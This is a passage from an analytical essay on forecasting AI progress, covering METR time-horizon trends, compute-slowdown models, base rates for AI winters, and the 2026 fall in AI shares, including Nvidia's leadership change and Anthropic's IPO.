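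The estimated trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

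In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But forecasters can't assume that the next tenfold increase will be as easy as the last, and a similar change in difficulty among much longer tasks could produce a stall or a sudden jump that they couldn't predict from the earlier trend.

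METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

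The likely reason is that training with rewards works best when a computer can check the answer. If so, AI could keep improving at code and mathematics while improving more slowly at choosing what to research, and a chart of software tasks would not show the difference.

Evidence from inside companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

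An error by a factor of 33 is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace often quoted for recent years, real work would lag the extrapolation by only 20 months, and at one every seven months by about three years. The more serious part of Naam's argument is that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. A constant lag would delay every milestone by the same amount, but slower growth would delay later milestones more. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether the lag is constant or growing.

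### What slower compute growth would do

None of these extrapolations allows for a change in the growth of compute, which has probably driven the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if that growth slowed. Their argument has three steps.

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a 1% increase in that product always raises the horizon by γ%, then the horizon's growth rate is γ times the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency.
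2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and improvements get harder to find. Under standard assumptions about research, efficiency then settles into growing at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate, g. The horizon's growth rate is then γ(1 + r)g.

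Since γ and r are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, a horizon of 5 hours must double five times to reach one working month, or about 167 hours. This takes about three years at one doubling every seven months, and about six years at half that rate.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because models reach 80% later than 50%, so more of the remaining growth comes after the slowdown. By contrast, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which extends the long-run trend without a slowdown, finds that requiring 80% instead of 50% adds only about a year.

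The weakest step is the first, because γ may not be constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms at several sizes. The horizon rose with compute roughly as expected, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Much of the levelling off disappeared when they adjusted for how much text each model was trained on. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

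Their scenario is also much milder than a winter, because OpenAI's compute keeps growing throughout. They assume that each dollar buys more computation every year, so in their model the horizon would lengthen even if spending were frozen. A loss of funding deep enough to shrink compute might slow progress more than the formula implies. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, another attempt to model such cuts, points out that researchers who discover a better algorithm still need compute to train a model with it, so a company with a tenth of the compute also takes longer to benefit from its own discoveries.

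### Early, or much later

Some forecasters think a slowdown in compute growth around 2030 is close to unavoidable, partly because of the time it takes to build things. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates these lead times for investments of different sizes.

| Investment by one AI company | What it mainly has to wait for | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
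| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Suppose a company multiplies its compute by ten each time it expands, but first waits to find out whether the last expansion was worth the money. If the wait is one year, its compute can grow tenfold a year, but if the wait is four years, it can grow only about 1.8-fold a year. Money also limits growth, since spending can't grow several-fold every year for long without becoming a large share of the economy.

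If compute drives progress, a slowdown changes the shape of a sensible forecast. Imagine someone at the end of 2026 who thinks that AGI needs between one and five more tenfold increases in compute, each number being equally likely. Compute grows tenfold every two years until the end of 2030, then tenfold every six years. The five possible dates are 2028, 2030, 2036, 2042 and 2048. There is a 40% chance of AGI within four years, and the other 60% is spread over the next eighteen. If AGI doesn't come by 2030, this person should expect a long wait. (Davidson's model behaves in much the same way when trials are increases in compute, because a slowdown means fewer trials a year.)

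One reply is that companies can order the next data centre before they know whether the last one was worth building, as long as investors let them. That would postpone the slowdown, but it would also make a market crash more likely, since this is how telecommunications companies came to lay cables for traffic that didn't exist.

A stronger reply is that AI may replace some of the missing compute by doing AI research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left this out of their main model, which treats experiments, not researchers, as the limit on finding better algorithms and so rules out a rapid acceleration through software alone. In an appendix they add researchers as a second input, and faster growth in research labour, human or AI, can then make up for some of the lost growth in compute. There is some evidence that this has begun. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study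 from November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that finding holds up and the effect continues, a forecast based on compute alone will predict too little progress in the 2030s. But AI researchers will run into the same shortage of compute if they need as many experiments as human researchers do.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* mentions both possibilities and advises against extending the trend much past tasks that take one working month. That seems sensible, since the two effects act in opposite directions and nobody has a good measure of either.

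### Illustration: a 25% chance of a slowdown

Suppose a milestone is three years away if AI keeps advancing at full speed and seven years away if it slows down, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%.

- The median is still three years, because there is a 75% chance that the milestone arrives then.
- The mean is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7, which is four years.

The median would not move until the chance of a stall reached 50%, when it would jump. So two forecasters can publish the same median even though one considers a stall impossible and the other gives it a 40% chance. The median may be enough for somebody preparing for the milestone, which will probably arrive in three years whichever forecaster is right. But a company that needs the milestone in order to repay its loans also has to know the chance of a stall, because four extra years of interest could ruin it.

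### Illustration: fourteen quiet years

The chance of a slowdown has to come from somewhere, and the obvious place to look is AI's own history. From 1956 to 2012, on the traditional count, AI had two winters in 56 years, or one every 28 years on average. If winters start at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 14 years after 2012 is

e^(−14 × 2/56) = e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

If Haigh is right that there was only one winter, the chance is e^(−0.25), or 78%. (AI shares fell in 2026, but a fall in share prices isn't in itself a winter.)

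A quiet period of this length was likely even if nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence that winters have become rarer. Suppose someone in 2012 thought it equally likely that the old rate still applied and that winters were over for good. After 14 quiet years, they should put the chance that winters are over at 62% on the traditional count, or 56% on Haigh's. At the traditional rate, the chance of going without a winter falls to 5% only after about 84 years.

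The same numbers don't support predicting an imminent winter either. At the traditional rate, the chance of one starting in the next five years is about 16%.

### Are past winters a good comparison?

These calculations assume that AI before 2012 belongs in the same reference class as AI today, which many people would deny. The early field depended on a few government officials, but by 2025 private investors were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI. Businesses and the public pay for the technology, and a very large number of people use it. It also helps build its successors, which no expert system did to any great extent. On this view, a winter now would require millions of customers to give up something they already find useful.

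But AI also had customers in the 1980s, and the one winter that historians agree on followed what was then the field's most commercial period. Revenue protects a field only while customers think its products are worth more than they cost, and many buyers of expert systems stopped thinking so. Private funding can also disappear quickly, as makers of AI for office work found after 2021.

The strongest reasons to compare today's AI industry with the old one are its few funders and its reliance on one method. A handful of companies pay for most of the largest models, much as ARPA once paid for most of the field, so a few boards could do a lot of damage if they changed their minds. Nearly all of these companies depend on deep learning. When self-driving cars ran into trouble, investors could move to chatbots, which worked. If deep learning itself stopped improving, they would have no obvious branch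 of AI to move to.

The number of past AI winters does not settle the argument for either side. Because AI companies now have revenue and users, a sudden loss of government grants is much less dangerous than it was in 1973, so that part of the history is a poor guide to what would happen now. But revenue and users do little to prevent a technical stall, and they would not save a company that had borrowed on the assumption that no stall would come. The 1980s remain useful for studying how customers respond when a product costs more to maintain than they expected.

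Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between imminent superintelligence and business as usual. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which fits METR's results. If they are right, late profits could disappoint AI's investors even if the models improve on schedule, and a forecaster who tracked only the models would miss this kind of setback.

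The most recent large panel gave later dates than the trend lines imply. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, assuming that it happens this century. This assumption makes the dates earlier than they would be without it. Someone who gives even odds by 2050 on that assumption, but sees only an 80% chance of the milestone this century, thinks there is a 40% chance of it by 2050.

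Both dates are 21 to 24 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found predictors have favoured since the 1950s. That doesn't make them wrong, and the milestone is far more demanding than a month-long software task. But readers can't tell from a single median whether the panel expects slow, steady progress or sees a fair chance of early success followed by a long delay. Researchers could find out by asking the panel for the chance of a major slowdown before 2035, then for two dates, one with the slowdown and one without.

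## The fall in AI shares in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI shares fell steeply while AI models kept improving quickly. Investors had come to doubt that data centres would earn back their cost. In November, American voters elected many opponents of data centres, and a scandal forced out the head of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The market crash had not become an AI winter by the end of November, because AI companies could still raise very large sums.

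### The cost of data centres

Companies describe the size of an AI data centre by the electrical power it needs. In June the technology critic Ed Zitron added up the industry's plans. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Slowing Down*, cites a count of 190 gigawatts of planned data centres and a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that each gigawatt would cost $80–100 billion. Multiplying the two gives $15–19 trillion. (Zitron's own total is $9.5–15 trillion, which fits a price of $50–80 billion.)

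Companies will not build everything they have planned. *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the sell-off from 凤凰网, reports that the European Central Bank estimated large American technology companies might spend up to $5.5 trillion by 2030. At Huang's prices, that would pay for 55 to 69 gigawatts, about a third of the planned capacity.

The largest builders are the "hyperscalers", companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run enormous data centres. They had paid for most of the construction out of their profits, but by 2026 they were also borrowing heavily. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that hyperscalers were issuing 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, up from under 1% in 2024. Google's parent company also sold $85 billion of shares in June. Neoclouds,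 smaller companies that rent out AI chips, had more debt and less profit.

Some obligations don't appear as debt in company accounts. For example, a technology company may rent a data centre for four years and promise the owner that, if it leaves, it will make up any fall in the building's value below an agreed figure. The company may record no liability for that promise. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) mentions a $28 billion guarantee of this kind by Meta. A company is most likely to have to pay when demand for data centres is weak, which is also when it can least afford to.

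### Circular financing

Many of the deals were circular, meaning that a supplier invested in its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in a neocloud. The neocloud borrows another $20 billion from banks and spends all $30 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker then reports $30 billion of sales, $10 billion of which came from its own investment.

If enough people rent the chips, the neocloud repays the banks and everybody gains. Car manufacturers also lend money to their customers, and nobody finds that suspicious. But if too few people rent them, the losses arrive together:

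1. The neocloud's shares become worthless, and the chipmaker loses its $10 billion.
2. The neocloud cancels its next order, so the chipmaker's sales fall too.
3. The banks take the chips and try to sell them while other neoclouds are doing the same, so they recover only part of their $20 billion.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 publicly disclosed deals made since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an article on the IMF's blog. The IMF called this "wrong-way risk" because an investor's shares and loans lose value just when the promised revenue is in doubt.

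These figures show how closely the companies depend on each other, but they don't show that the demand is false. Whether it is depends on how much people outside these companies pay to use AI. The $1.4 trillion doesn't measure that, because it consists of promises the companies have made to each other.

### Record prices and official warnings, May to October

Share prices were at record highs on 27 May, when the ECB's vice-president, Luis de Guindos, called the risk of a market correction "elevated". briefs.co's *The ECB's Vice President Just Said The Risk Of A Stock Correction* (2026) notes that the bank, in its financial stability review published the same day, described the risks as apparently underestimated.

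Some AI shares began to fall soon afterwards. The Chinese developer Zhipu reached HK$2,980 a share in late June and was falling by 20 July, according to 钛媒体's *AI开始挤泡沫* ("AI begins to squeeze out its bubble"). MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had peaked in mid-March. The decline was uneven at first, and Nvidia was still worth more than $5 trillion on 17 August, according to Ara's *ECB experts warn that the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026).

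On that day five ECB economists argued that a correction was likely even if AI succeeded. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), a post on the bank's blog that gives the economists' own views, offers two explanations of why new technologies so often lead to a boom and a bust. The first is that overconfident investors pay too much. The second applies even if nobody makes a mistake. While few companies use a technology, its failure would hurt only their investors, who can protect themselves by also owning unrelated shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, few unrelated shares are left. Investors then want a higher return for taking the risk, so they pay less for the same profits.

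A small change in the return investors want can change a share's price a lot. A share that pays $10 a year forever is worth $200 to investors who want 5% a year, and $143 to those who want 7%. The price falls by 29% even though the company earns as much as before. A fall in AI shares is therefore weak evidence that the technology has stalled.

The economists added that nobody can know the timing in advance. Their examples were railways, electricity, radio and the internet, which are all famous partly for their booms. Goldfarb and Kirsch's longer list of innovations includes many that had no bubble, so the economists' word "likely" may be a little strong. AI shares did fall within three months, but the economists deserve only modest credit because their forecast gave no date.

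The IMF became more worried during the year. In April it thought a slowdown in AI investment could hurt companies that relied on circular financing, but that the effect on financial stability appeared "modest currently". By 13 October it listed a fall in AI shares and debt among the three main risks to markets. It also pointed out that investors were borrowing more to buy shares. An investor who borrows $50 to buy $100 of shares loses 40% of their own money when the price falls by 20%, and may have to sell, which lowers the price further.

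Investors disagreed about how soon the boom would end. 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) is a Chinese summary of an essay by the investor Ruchir Sharma in *Foreign Affairs*. It reports that in early October the hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio thought the bubble was close to bursting, while another investor, Mike Novogratz, thought the mania had not yet peaked. Sharma expected rising interest rates on government bonds to set off the crash by making money scarce, but he thought the technology would survive it.

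### Nvidia and Jensen Huang

Investors were already "pulling back funding" by 26 October, according to *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026). Three days later, *The New York Times* published the first of several stories about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to the timeline in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals* (Steele, 2026). The newspaper reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. It later reported employees' accounts of another affair, with an executive who reported directly to him. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that he apologised for being unfaithful to his wife and resigned on 12 November. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive.

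Nvidia's shares opened 12–14% lower that morning but were down only about 4% by midday (Inquisitr, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO*, 2026). The company's value had dropped below $4 trillion, a loss of more than a fifth since 17 August.

Published figures for Nvidia's fall vary because they cover different periods. *The great Generative AI unraveling*, by the deep-learning critic Gary Marcus (2026), gives 29% for the six months to 13 November. *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 26% from the end of October to 28 November. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 22 November, gives 48% from the shares' 2026 high.

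More than half of the fall in Nvidia's shares probably had nothing to do with the scandal about Huang. If the price was about the same on 20 and 28 November, shares worth $100 at the high were worth $52 on both dates. Since they fell 26% in November, they were worth about $70 at the end of October. They had already lost about 30% by then, and only the last two trading days of October came after the first story about Huang.

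Other companies' share prices suggest the same. In the six months to 13 November, shares in the software and data-centre company Oracle fell 35% and those in the neocloud CoreWeave fell 54%. Both companies had borrowed heavily, and their shares fell further than Nvidia's.

The 26% fall in November is harder to explain, because voters elected a new Congress on the 3rd, between the first story and the resignation. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that politicians who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. Any precise estimate of how much of the fall was due to the scandal would therefore be a guess.

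Huang's departure may matter more for its effect on other companies' financing. Nvidia had invested in many of its customers, which CNA's *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector concerns* (2026) gives as a reason Nvidia's crisis could hurt the whole industry. According to Marcus's *Game over, man?* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* expected Kress to limit such deals. Investing more cautiously would make Nvidia safer, but some neoclouds could struggle to find another investor.

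### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public a week after Huang resigned. It raised $81.3 billion. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

| Date | Price of an Anthropic share | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to investors | $83.00 | – |
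| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | 9% lower |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1% lower |

People who bought Anthropic shares at the first trade had lost 27% by the close on 24 November, while those who got shares in the offering had lost about 1%. The first-day prices are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and those for 24 November are from *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). The stock market as a whole was weak, and US share indexes reached their lowest level in seven months on the day of Anthropic's debut (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

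Both optimists and pessimists can cite this episode. The market valued Anthropic at a little over $1.3 trillion on its first day, when some people had hoped for $2 trillion. But the field broke the record for raising money from the public, which does not happen in an AI winter. Anthropic also keeps the $81.3 billion it raised, whatever happens to its share price. A lower price mainly means that the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount next time. To raise another $80 billion, it would have to sell about 720 million shares at $111.50, or 980 million at $81.91.

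### Mackintosh's comparison with 2000

Mackintosh compared seven technology companies that were already listed in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and still are.

| Company | Fall from its high to the end of 2000 | Fall from its 2026 high to about 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
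| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall is 52% in the first column and 51% in the second. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 15% in 2000 and by 12% in 2026. In both years investors moved money into other industries. Healthcare shares, for instance, rose 24% from late April 2026.

The resemblance is striking, but all seven companies survived. A list made in 2000 would have included companies that later went bankrupt, so the first column probably understates the damage. Some of the seven have also changed a great deal. Nvidia in 2000 was a small maker of graphics chips for games, so a fall in its share price was weak evidence about the internet.

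That crash was also still at an early stage at the end of 2000. The Nasdaq kept falling until late 2002, after a recession had begun in 2001. Mackintosh notes that 2026 had so far had no recession. His comparison shows how bad the first months were, but an investor who sees the same pattern in December 2026 can't tell whether prices will recover or halve again.

### Nvidia's sales and the models' results

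Nvidia's revenue in its fiscal third quarter, which ended in late October, was 103% higher than a year earlier, even though the shares were falling during that time. Shareholders pay for many years of future profits, and they had apparently decided that those profits would be smaller or arrive later than they had thought.

But rising revenue does not rule out a serious slump. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the internet, had 66% more revenue in the quarter to October 2000 than a year earlier. By the quarter to April 2001, its revenue was lower than a year earlier. Customers stop ordering equipment after they lose funding, so a supplier's sales fall relatively late in a slump. Some of Nvidia's revenue also came from customers it had helped to finance.

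Technical results are better evidence about the technology than share prices. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had given as an example of something nobody could put a date on. Models also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

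A market crash and rapid technical progress were therefore happening together. Railway traffic and internet traffic also grew while shares in those industries crashed. But the November models ran on computers that companies had ordered a year or more before, so good results in late 2026 can't show that research will be unaffected by that autumn's fall in share prices.

### From share prices to research

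A fall in share prices could slow AI research through a chain of effects.

1. **Money becomes dearer.** A company has to sell more shares to raise the same sum. Lenders, who see a smaller cushion beneath their loans, charge more or refuse.
2. **Companies cancel or postpone data centres.** They usually finish the ones that are nearly complete, because a half-built data centre earns nothing.
3. **Compute grows more slowly.** Because of the time it takes to build data centres, cancellations in late 2026 would mostly affect the supply from 2028.
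4. **Laboratories run fewer experiments.** They find fewer improvements to their methods and train smaller models than they had planned.

Higher interest rates have a small direct effect on the cost of chips. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for chips that last five years and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over that time. It pays $2.37 billion a year at 6% interest and $2.57 billion at 9%, an increase of 8%. For a railway that repays the same sum over thirty years, the same change in interest raises the yearly payment by 34%. Most of the cost of chips comes from replacing them every few years, so many companies will need new loans that often, like Hyman Minsky's speculative borrowers. Being refused a loan would hurt them far more than paying a higher rate.

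In the last step, a shortfall in total compute could cause a proportionally larger shortfall in compute for research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute, half for paying customers and half for research. It plans to have 200 units next year, divided the same way, but a developer cancels a data centre and it gets only 150. Customers still want 100 units, and the laboratory needs their money, so research gets 50, the same as this year. A shortfall of a quarter in total compute has prevented any growth in compute for research. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, if compute stops growing, the length of tasks AI can complete eventually stops growing too.

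Neocloud failures could also have the opposite effect. New owners could rent out the failed companies' chips cheaply, as the buyers of bankrupt telecommunications networks did with their cables, and a laboratory with cash might then get more compute for its money. But optical fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips have a useful life of roughly four to six years, so compute would stay cheap only briefly unless somebody kept buying new chips.

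By late November the clearest signs of trouble were still at the first step. Marcus quotes a Bloomberg report that banks were selling off AI loans and that buyers of technology bonds were refusing to buy more, and describes a news bulletin that the neocloud Nscale had committed to more than it could afford. These reports suggest that credit was tightening. If it stays tight for a year, the second step will probably follow.

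### Cash, revenue and governments

The hyperscalers' profits are the best protection. According to *AI 거품 붕괴, 닷컴 몰락보다 더 치명적일 수도* (송, 2026), a Korean report on a *Wall Street Journal* article of 25 November, they had so far paid for most data centre construction with their own cash. Advertising and ordinary cloud services would keep earning money even if AI didn't, so these companies could keep building through a credit shortage, though they could also decide not to. The IMF found that the cash they had left after investment was falling fast, so this protection is weakening.

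Revenue protects the AI laboratories less well. Tangermann writes that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 and that the company still lost $42 billion. At that rate, the $81.3 billion from the share offering would last just under two years, though it might last much longer because accounting losses often include non-cash items. In a crisis, a laboratory could probably survive by cutting back on training new models and earning enough to keep serving its existing ones, but this would slow its research.

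Governments could lend money, guarantee loans or buy compute themselves. They would have the most reason to help laboratories and chip factories they consider important for defence, so state support might protect research better than shareholders. But Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high government debt and renewed inflation leave much less room to support the economy than in the past. Andersson and colleagues make the same point about cutting interest rates.

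A deep recession would weaken all three protections at once. Barclays attributed a quarter of US economic growth in 2025 to AI investment, according to 송. Shares made up 35% of American households' net wealth, compared with 26% at the peak of the dot-com boom, so a crash could reduce spending more than the dot-com crash did. The Harvard economist Jeremy Stein expected more economic damage than after 2000, though not a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis. One of Barclays' economists was less worried about the United States, because most of the money spent on data centres pays for imported chips. Much of the damage would then fall on South Korea and other Asian exporters.

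### The sceptics and their critics

Marcus's financial argument could hold even if AI keeps improving as fast as it has. He has argued since 2023 that the leading companies use similar methods and data, so none can stay far ahead. They therefore have to compete on price, and the profits go to their customers. Training is also getting more expensive, and he cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. Railways had much the same problem in the 1840s, when shareholders lost money even though passengers gained a great deal.

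Marcus's argument is stronger than his 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. But he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, and the delay was expensive for anyone who acted on his warning. Even after the fall, an Nvidia share cost around $150, more than three times its price in August 2023. On 13 November he also thought that Anthropic's offering could be in jeopardy, but six days later it raised a record sum.

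Zitron estimated that lenders were providing barely $250 billion a year for data centres, and that they would have to provide between $500 billion and $1 trillion to build what companies had planned. He also listed about $375 billion that Anthropic had promised to spend on compute and chips, and argued that it could pay only by reaching its own projection of $174 billion in annual revenue by 2029. The IMF's figures later supported his worry about debt. His estimate of the lending needed is less useful, because it assumes that companies will build every project they have announced. If they cancel half, many investors will lose money, but the industry will need far less financing.

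Optimists reply that the companies at the centre of this boom are much sounder than those of 2000. 凤凰网 points out that many internet companies then had no profits and ran out of money as soon as their shares fell, whereas today's technology giants have other businesses and can postpone projects. It describes the fall as a bubble slowly losing air and considers a crash like that of 2000 unlikely. This argument is convincing for Microsoft but much less so for neoclouds, which have no other business. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that analysts at three investment firms stayed positive about Anthropic, while another analyst called the drop "the real price discovery".

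Some critics thought prices had not fallen far enough. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) called the plunge "a good beginning".

The central question in the dispute is whether customers outside the circular deals will pay enough to cover the cost of the chips before the chips wear out. Neither share prices nor Nvidia's total revenue shows whether they will. It would help if AI companies published how much of their revenue came from businesses in which they or their suppliers had invested.

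### Slowdowns chosen by policy

AI progress could also slow because people decide that it should. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the most advanced laboratories. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. If a laboratory made one such model every twelve months, the wait would extend that cycle to fourteen or fifteen months at most, and to less if human researchers kept working in the meantime.

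Voters can slow the industry too. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. A local ban may only move a project to another county, but a national limit would have a larger effect. After the elections, investors had to take that possibility seriously.

Forecasters should distinguish these causes from a crash because they have different implications for the technology. A law that delays a model by three months does not show that the methods have stopped working, and a later government could repeal the law. A crash can do unintended damage that no government can simply reverse, for example by bankrupting the companies that were going to build the data centres.

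The price of renting AI chips should help to distinguish a political setback from a commercial one. If voters block data centres while demand keeps growing, compute becomes scarce and rents rise. If customers lose interest or neoclouds sell off their equipment, there is too much compute and rents fall. Rents will be harder to interpret when both setbacks happen together. Both happened in November, and the election results were one reason investors sold.
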